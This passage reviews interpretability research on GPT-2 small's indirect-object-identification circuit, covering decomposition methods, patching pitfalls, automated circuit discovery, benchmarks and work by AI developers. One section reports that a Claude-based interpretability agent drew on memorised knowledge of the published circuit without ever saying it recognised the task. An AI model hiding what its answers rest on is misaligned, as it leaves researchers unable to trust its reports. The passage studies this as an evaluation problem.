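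The first MLP probably helps turn each token's vector into a form that later heads can use. Wang and colleagues calculate their copy scores starting from the residual stream just after this MLP.

Layer normalisation causes a smaller problem by making a head's effect depend partly on what every other component has written. Wang and colleagues ignored the final rescaling when they compared a Name Mover's attention with what it writes, after finding that accounting for it was complicated and gave similar results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda report in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the scale varies little from one input to another, which makes the shortcut reasonable for a normal run, though it is less safe after an ablation.

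### Why can a head be too coarse a unit?

Path patching shows that the link from S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to Name Mover 9.9 matters, but it doesn't show which of the signals 8.6 sends are responsible. Head 8.6 can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which leaves room for several signals, and the S-Inhibition Heads do send both a position signal and a token signal. Path patching replaces everything 8.6 sends to 9.9 at once, so it can't separate the effects of these signals.

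Sparse autoencoders offer a finer view by breaking each activation down into a few features from a long fixed list. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, on the outputs of all 12 heads together, so that a feature could be spread over several heads. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which led to their estimate that 90% of heads have more than one job. The estimate relies on human judgement of a few features per head, but they confirmed the extra jobs of Backup Name Mover 10.2 by ablation, without the autoencoders.

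Using the same method, they found that the position signal depends on the word "and". This is the clearest revision so far to the account of what the circuit's heads pass to one another. But they couldn't describe the whole circuit in terms of features, because the autoencoders weren't accurate enough in layer 0 and in the layers with the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. Even on ordinary text, the layer 8 autoencoder was the weakest of the twelve. It preserved 76% of the benefit that the model gets from that layer's attention, and they could interpret only 60% of a sample of its features.

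*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* states the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that each activation is roughly a sum of a few vectors from one fixed dictionary. An autoencoder may miss information that the model stores in another way.

### Splitting the link between two heads

Singular value decomposition needs no training. It rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another:

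*W* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each number *s* is the strength of one component. One head's QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 components, or 65 if the calculation includes the OV matrix's biases.

Merullo and colleagues used this to find the pointer that the S-Inhibition Heads send. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one matrix reads what another writes:

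composition score = ‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ / (‖*W*₁‖ ‖*W*₂‖)

‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score was too noisy to use for whole heads, since pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. After the heads were split into components, one component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components for its link to 9.9. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 also connected to the S-Inhibition Heads mainly through two components. No similarly small set of components stood out in the link from Previous Token Heads to Induction Heads.

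This strongly supports the original account, because path patching had found the same links by a different method. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Merullo and colleagues knew from the IOI paper which pairs of heads to examine.

They also showed that the channel matters outside IOI. On web text, the S-Inhibition Heads were active mainly in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong, such as at a comma after several items. So they built a task in which a text names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. With three objects, GPT-2 small got 64% right. Setting the outputs of three S-Inhibition components to values that pointed to the right object raised this to 86%. With eight objects, the same intervention reached about 51%, roughly what the model scored on four objects without it.

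The researchers had to know the right answer to choose those values, so this isn't a way to make the model better at the task. It does show that the channel can point to more than two items, though less precisely as the list grows. "S-Inhibition" seems to be one use of a more general mechanism for picking an item from a list.

### Tracing signals through single attention scores

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the QK matrix instead. If *x*ᵢ is the stream at the position a head attends from and *x*ⱼ the stream at the position it attends to, the attention score is a sum of 64 terms:

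score = Σ *s*ₖ (*x*ᵢ · *u*ₖ)(*v*ₖ · *x*ⱼ)

They treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and call the rest the signal. When head 8.6 attended strongly to a token, the signal consistently contained about the same six terms. Previous Token Head 4.11 used mainly one term, which makes sense because it only has to identify the adjacent position. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 used many, which also makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens.

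Their rule for separating signal from noise discards all the terms that cancel, so it tends to produce a small signal anyway. The recurrence of the same terms across 256 sentences is better evidence. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) adds a control. In a toy model, attention split into a few terms only when the input contained a feature the head had to detect. In Pythia's IOI heads, the split generally became sparser between the start and end of training, which shouldn't happen if the rule alone produced the sparsity.

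Franco and Crovella then asked which earlier heads had written the signal that the Name Movers read at END. When they used all 64 terms, many unrelated heads in the middle layers scored highly. With only the signal terms, head 8.6 stood out for both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for 9.9. These are three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, and they found them in normal runs of the model, without altered sentences or ablations.

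They repeated this step backwards through the model to build a full map. When they kept only the most frequent connections, the map contained 69% of the heads in the original circuit, and about half of the map's heads were in that circuit. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, which follows a head only when more than half of its attention is on one token. The S-Inhibition Heads' attention to S2 averages just 0.51. The method also leaves out the MLPs.

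The map adds to the original account in two ways. Wang and colleagues hadn't searched for heads that influence the Name Movers' keys, and the map shows heads adding information at Mary's position very early in the model. It also includes head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave") and sends information to both Previous Token Head 4.11 and S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

Franco and Crovella tested whether the connections matter by removing the signal from individual ones, which typically changed the length of the affected vector by less than 1%. For almost every connection they tested, removing the signal lowered the logit difference and strengthening the signal raised it. The map therefore describes connections that the model uses, though many of them have small effects.

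### Several jobs, or parts of one?

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the MLPs as well as the heads into smaller components. They trained a mask that keeps or suppresses each component, aiming to preserve the model's output while keeping few components. On IOI, the mask removed 91% of the components. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one 77% of the time. The heads in the original circuit kept many strong components, while those outside it kept almost none.

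That supports the choice of heads, but a method that changes nearly a quarter of the answers has lost some of the mechanism. The mask also shows only which components are enough to approximate the output.

Ahmad and colleagues looked inside Name Mover 9.6 and described three of its components as separate functions. One responds positively to names and negatively to words such as "went" and "gave". Another also responds to names, usually more strongly when a name is first mentioned. The third responds to the first token in the text, whatever it is. They take this as evidence that one head carries out several independent computations.

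The first two look more like parts of 9.6's known job, because a head that copies names has to tell names from other words. Franco and Crovella found that the signal 9.9 reads also separates names from other words. The third may reflect the fact that many heads attend to the first token when they have nothing to move. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each component causes.

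### Can patching find a signal that the model doesn't use?

A researcher can patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If **v** is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

patched activation = *b* + (*a*·**v** − *b*·**v**)**v**

where *a* and *b* are the two original activations. Only the part along **v** changes. If the output then changes as if B had some property of A, it's tempting to conclude that **v** is where the model stores that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warn that this can be wrong.

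They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For input *x*, its three internal values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet neither of the two values the patch changed carries the input to the output in a normal run. The patch works because the first value differs between the two inputs and the second, which is normally dormant, can affect the output.

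MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks them back to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in between have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal at END between the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, both in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after that layer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the intended effect on the model's output.

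| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Preferred name changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

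A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the entire MLP doesn't reduce the preference for Mary at all, even though the trained MLP direction seems to carry nearly half of the signal. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output also eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so it's a much better candidate for the signal that the Name Movers read. Merullo and colleagues took their pointer's direction from the weights instead of training it to change the answer, which provides an extra safeguard.

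### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that it is normal for neural networks to spread information over several directions. They also argue that a direction isn't illusory just because part of it has no effect downstream.

They also argue that the test can reject good directions. In the tiny network, the third value is the real route, but its direction also has a part that can't affect the output. When they removed that part and patched along the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

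This counterexample doesn't work as stated. The figure of 1.8 comes from using the remaining part at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the length restored, the output is 5, so the test doesn't reject the third value. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does restore the length, but they expected this to make the problem worse. The test doesn't reject the misleading direction either, because removing its disconnected part makes it the same as the other direction, which gives 5. A network with a single output is too simple to show whether the test works.

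Their objection to the measurements is stronger. The MLP direction changed the preferred name in only about 4% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several heads share the signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

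The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They also found that the MLPs at END carry almost no information about name position in any layer. Neither group thinks the MLP in layer 8 carries the signal, and this view fits the original circuit. The advice for researchers is to compare a promising direction with a patch of the whole component before drawing conclusions from the direction.

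### One signal across several heads

Wu and colleagues also used the search to test individual heads. Patching a trained direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 produced the expected name in about 48% of cases, compared with 0% for any single head in that layer. Leaving out S-Inhibition Heads 8.6 and 8.10 lowered the success rate most, as the original account would predict, but patching only those two produced the expected name in less than 20% of cases. The researchers concluded that the signal is spread over all the heads in the layer.

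The 0% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When a researcher patches only head 8.6, the other three S-Inhibition Heads still send the original signal, so the preferred name may not change even if 8.6 sends a quarter of it. The gap between 20% and 48% suggests that heads outside the circuit also contribute. But some of the gap could arise because the search has more directions available when it can combine more heads.

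### Can features explain the model's failures?

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguish the sentences GPT-2 small fails from those it gets right. They count 61 failures and describe the model's 79.7% accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. But Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is how often the model ranked the correct name above the other name, regardless of how it ranked any other word. In many of the 61 failures, the model may therefore have ranked the correct name above the other name but some other word first.

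Of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. It was more active on failures because it responds to the word "keys", and most of the failures were sentences about "the keys". The researchers had averaged the features over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a sentence ending "gave the keys to".

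They then tested whether the feature caused the failures. When they removed it from the stream, the model got two of the 45 "keys" sentences right, down from three. They also repeated the analysis on five sets of sentences. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences in every set, but this feature was the strongest in only one.

The features also did not predict failure better than the raw activations. Given one sentence where the model failed and one where it succeeded, a simple classifier using the best 100 features would rank the failure as riskier 92.7% of the time. The same classifier reached 92.9% using the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The features made it easier to see that the object was involved, but they didn't show how it affects the answer.

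The audit also examined the residual stream as it enters layer 8, partly because the researchers expected it to represent the candidate answer by then. But in the original circuit, two of the four S-Inhibition Heads haven't acted at that point, and the Name Movers don't copy a name to END until layers 9 and 10. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the failures arise in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues learned more about the model's wrong choices of name by tracing the object's influence through the S-Inhibition Heads.

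## How independent was the work, and what did others build on it?

Wang and colleagues worked outside OpenAI, but they used its weights, and many of their ideas came from Anthropic.

### Who did the work, and with what?

All five researchers listed Redwood Research as their affiliation, and one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, was also a professor at UC Berkeley. In their acknowledgements, they thank eleven people for feedback and name no funder. Redwood ran mostly on philanthropic grants, the largest from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

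OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried that people would use the largest version to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest model in February and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. GPT-2 small had been public for more than three years when the IOI paper appeared. OpenAI kept the training data private, so outsiders could study the finished model's internals but couldn't repeat its training with one setting changed, as a clean test of whether dropout caused the backup heads would require.

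The researchers used and extended EasyTransformer, Nanda's library for reading and changing a model's activations. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and its interface was inspired by Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool. He later renamed the library TransformerLens, and much of the later work on this circuit uses it.

The Redwood researchers also took much of their vocabulary from Anthropic's published research. They split heads into QK and OV matrices as Elhage and colleagues had, and used Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads. Six of the nine heads in the circuit's early layers are Previous Token or Induction Heads, two types that Anthropic had already described. Redwood itself added path patching, the Backup Name Movers and the three tests of a circuit.

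"Outside" therefore means that the researchers had no special access and didn't need a developer's approval to start, continue or publish the work. They still depended on a model and theory that developers had chosen to share.

### Automating the search

Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit paper's five authors, soon helped to automate the slowest part of the work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), does the patching. Redwood supported the project through REMIX, a programme for people new to this kind of research, and two of the ACDC paper's five authors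 were independent or at a small nonprofit.

ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its value on an altered sentence. If *D* is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the remaining circuit's, ACDC permanently removes an edge when

*D*(without the edge) − *D*(with the edge) < τ

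where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues split each head into separate query, key, value and output nodes, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges, and the published IOI circuit 1,041 of them.

In the IOI run that Conmy and colleagues illustrate, every head that ACDC kept was in the published circuit. But when they used logit difference as the measure, ACDC couldn't find the Negative Name Movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so removing them looks harmless or even helpful. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the IOI result when it describes ACDC as having rediscovered complete circuits for tasks such as IOI without human intervention.

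ACDC also needs a run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients. If an edge carries *e* on the original sentence and *e*\* on the altered one, then

estimated effect of patching the edge = (*e*\* − *e*) · (gradient of the measure with respect to *e*)

Two forward runs provide all the values and one backward run provides all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

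The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the edge's value, which is often wrong. On a different task in a smaller model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. Still, this method matched circuits found by humans better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which Syed and colleagues called surprising. A rough ranking may be enough when important edges stand out. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. Syed and colleagues suggested using the estimate to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later version by Hanna and colleagues averages gradients over several intermediate points, which makes the circuits more faithful.

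Neither method allows well for the fact that an edge's importance can depend on which other edges are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, dealt with this by training all the choices together. They gave every edge an adjustable number *z* between 0 and 1 and fed the receiving component a mixture:

input from the edge = *z* × (original value) + (1 − *z*) × (value on the altered sentence)

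The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the *z* values so that the circuit matches the full model's predictions with as few edges as possible. At the end, each *z* becomes 0 or 1. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, the method produced a circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's at the same faithfulness.

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model has 3.88 million edges, and a circuit with about 1,550 of them (0.04%) matched its performance on a logic task. The model is far too large to search by hand in this way. But the result is a list of connections, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that automated methods of this kind don't yet show what each component does.

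### The same task in other models

Researchers also looked for the circuit in other models. This matters because a finding about one old model could be an accident of its training. Wang and colleagues had compared their approach to the study of model organisms in biology, where work on one species leads to findings that apply to others.

The closest match came from GPT-2 medium, where Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the IOI circuit reproduces, although Redwood's first look had suggested something more complicated. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), they also found that the model uses much of the circuit for a different task, in which it must give the colour of one object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. When the researchers made four middle-layer heads behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour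 task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Knowledge of one circuit let them repair another, which is one of the better arguments for studying an artificial task closely.

Other models are less similar. In a list of ideas on Nanda's walkthrough page, Conmy noted that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, does IOI by combining MLPs, while a set of GPT-2-style models trained at Stanford all seemed to share one method. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues identified 14 heads in seven classes. These include Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and Induction Heads, but no Duplicate Token Heads. One head suppresses the subject's name at the output, which helps the model answer correctly.

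Researchers may also apply the GPT-2 circuit's labels to other models too readily. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the only head that the Pythia study had called a Previous Token Head. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases. Because the GPT-2 circuit gave researchers a set of roles to expect, they may have been tempted to find a head for each one.

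### A benchmark task and an answer key

IOI is now a standard task for testing interpretability methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which a mostly academic group published in 2025, includes it as one of four tasks. MIB scores proposed circuits of different sizes by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, and doesn't require them to contain the attention heads Redwood identified. Methods based on gradients and on trained masks did best at finding circuits.

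Other studies treat the published heads as the right answer and count how many a method finds. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) did both in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced CircuitKIT, a library with one interface for 13 discovery methods. They ran six of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. In the table, a score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour. The patching score is measured with everything outside the circuit replaced by values from an altered sentence, and the ablation score with everything outside it replaced by zeros.

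| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads found (of 15) | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| The same, averaging gradients along a straight path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| The same, with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| Trained mask with an information limit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
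| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

Contextual decomposition, which tracks how much of each activation derives from a chosen part of the model, is among the best methods on both behavioural scores, but it fails completely when judged against the published circuit because it finds none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which Redwood never searched, so it may have found a part of the mechanism that the published circuit leaves out. ACDC's low scores are also weak evidence of how well ACDC works, because Seth and colleagues had to force its set of edges into a fixed number of components.

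They also ran one gradient method on IOI in models from six families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The patching score was at least 0.91 in all six, but the ablation score ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. A tool can now produce a circuit for this task in about a minute, but how good the circuit looks depends heavily on the test.

Another weakness of the IOI circuit as an answer key is that researchers disagree about which heads belong in it. Seth and colleagues count 15 heads, Haklay and colleagues count 18 because they leave out the eight backups, and Zhang and Nanda looked for 13. Conmy and colleagues warned in 2023 that circuits found by humans probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, and they described their own "ground truth" as not fully reliable. Later tests of the IOI circuit confirmed these problems, so a method that finds a different circuit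 may be right.

### AI agents that already know the answer

The most recent problem is that language models have been trained on the paper. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, to work out what each head in a known circuit does, a step that automated discovery leaves undone. They gave the agent the heads, and it could view attention patterns, patch activations and write new test sentences. GPT-5 then judged whether each explanation matched a published description. Across six circuits, the agent seemed competitive with human experts, though it didn't consistently match them. It did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

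The researchers then asked Claude, without access to the web or any experiments, what it knew about the IOI circuit. Claude named the right paper and gave all the Name Mover, S-Inhibition, Previous Token and Induction Heads by number. It also gave all three Duplicate Token Heads, but wrongly included two others. Its notes described the task backwards, with the repeated name as the right answer, so it had evidently memorised the list of heads better than the idea behind them.

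GPT-5, the judge, also described the circuit from memory, but less accurately. It wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-Inhibition Head and said that Negative Name Mover 10.7 suppresses the subject's name, when on this task 10.7 mainly suppresses the correct name. In at least one answer, it also credited the circuit to "the Anthropic" work on IOI, though the circuit is one of the best-known results from outside the AI developers.

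Memory doesn't explain everything the agent did. When Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones, its explanations got much worse once more than 70% of the mixture was noise. An agent that only recited the paper wouldn't have been affected. Less noise made little difference, either because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still make out the pattern. The agent never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms, so a researcher who hadn't asked directly could easily have missed the problem.

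They also tried an evaluation that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the QK matrices of every pair of heads, and separately the OV matrices, and used the change in output as the distance between the two heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much closer heads were to their own group than to others. Redwood's classes scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28, and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average. A score of 0.21 is modest, but it supports the classes independently, because the test uses neither their names nor the experiments that produced them.

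### The three tests on a larger model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how far this kind of work has spread. The two Stanford researchers used a single high-end graphics card to study three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to label a new sentence after seeing up to a dozen examples with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

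In their account, heads in the middle layers mark each label with the type of sentence it followed. About 90 "reader" heads later attend to labels whose mark matches the new sentence, and copy them. Another 24 heads suppress the most recent label, much as the Negative Name Movers suppress a name. Removing these 24 from Qwen3-4B raised its preference for the right label by 1.39, nearly tripling it. Duplicate-token heads also help signal that a label has been repeated and that there is something worth copying.

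Gao and Gao adopted Redwood's three criteria but applied them more loosely. To test faithfulness, they kept only the named heads at the last position and left every earlier position intact, so the test covers how the model reads its examples but not how it stores them. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the named heads preserved none of the model's behavior, and random heads did no worse. The test became usable when they took the replacement values from closely matched prompts instead. Redwood had learned the same lesson from its early ablations.

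They estimate that the circuit kept about 60% of the model's preference with 79 heads. In one version of the test, their figures imply 49% for one kind of label and 59% for another. They later expanded the circuit to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, and it then outperformed the full model. They take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers that matter. But Redwood defines faithfulness as the gap between circuit and model in either direction. On the first kind of label, that gap grew from 0.28 with 79 heads to 0.89 with 189, so the larger circuit is less faithful. The heads it still omits mostly reduce the model's preference for the answer.

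They tested completeness by checking that each group of heads had the same effect on new prompts. This is useful, but it differs from Redwood's test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model. They acknowledge that they didn't run Redwood's minimality test, which checks whether a head matters once others are gone. Removing any single head from Qwen3-4B lowered its preference by at most 0.14, whereas removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. A list of individually important heads, which is roughly what the IOI paper provides, may not exist for this behaviour.

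### Circuit analysis inside the developers

Developers could apply the same techniques to models whose internals nobody else could access. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. They examined how, on multiple-choice questions, it gets from the correct answer to the corresponding letter.

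The basic techniques worked at that size. By measuring what components write to the logits, viewing attention patterns and patching activations, the researchers found a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the answer letter. They had less success explaining what the heads respond to. Some "correct letter" heads seemed to use a feature such as "second item in a list", and the researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values a great deal without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this feature explained only part of what the heads did. DeepMind had never released Chinchilla, so outsiders could neither check this result nor build on it.

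Anthropic went further in March 2025 and examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the public was using at the time. Its researchers described the method in *Circuit Tracing* and the findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features, rather than whole heads, lead to the model's output on one prompt. Building one takes several steps:

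1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, few of which are active at once. Each reads from the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the real model on a prompt and record where each head attends and how the model rescales the stream. Hold both fixed, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's.
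3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. With attention and rescaling fixed, this is simply the feature's activation multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights and the recorded attention.
4. Discard the features and connections that contribute little to the output, group similar features by hand and label them.
5. Test the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the real model.

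For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This follows the same logic as patching in a head's output from another sentence, but features are easier to interpret than heads.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the cases they published were among the successes. Even in successful cases, a graph captures only part of the computation, because its error terms stand for whatever the substitute model did not reproduce.

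The method also holds attention fixed, so its graphs can show that a head copied "Mary" but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is what the IOI circuit explains best. On an IOI sentence, the graphs would therefore miss the main effect of the S-Inhibition Heads. Later in 2025, Anthropic published an extension that traces which features cause a head to attend where it does.

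Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed a library for making attribution graphs on open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. Neuronpedia, a website run by a nonprofit, lets people generate and explore the graphs without writing code. Outsiders can now repeat the method, change it and look for cases where it fails, but they can't reproduce the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights or the transcoder it trained for the model.

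In methods and standards, the outside work compared well with the developers' own. Redwood's team gave the field a task, a way to trace connections between heads and a set of tests that researchers were still using four years later. Developers also took up the team's questions, as when McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether self-repair needs dropout. But the outside work drew on Anthropic's ideas from the start, and people often moved between developers and outside research. Nanda, for example, went from Anthropic to independent research and then to DeepMind, where he worked on the Chinchilla study.

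The developers were far ahead in studying the models that people use. Size is only part of the reason, since Princeton's researchers could search a 13-billion-parameter model once Meta had released it. No outsider, however skilled or well funded, could have made the Haiku graphs without Anthropic's cooperation.
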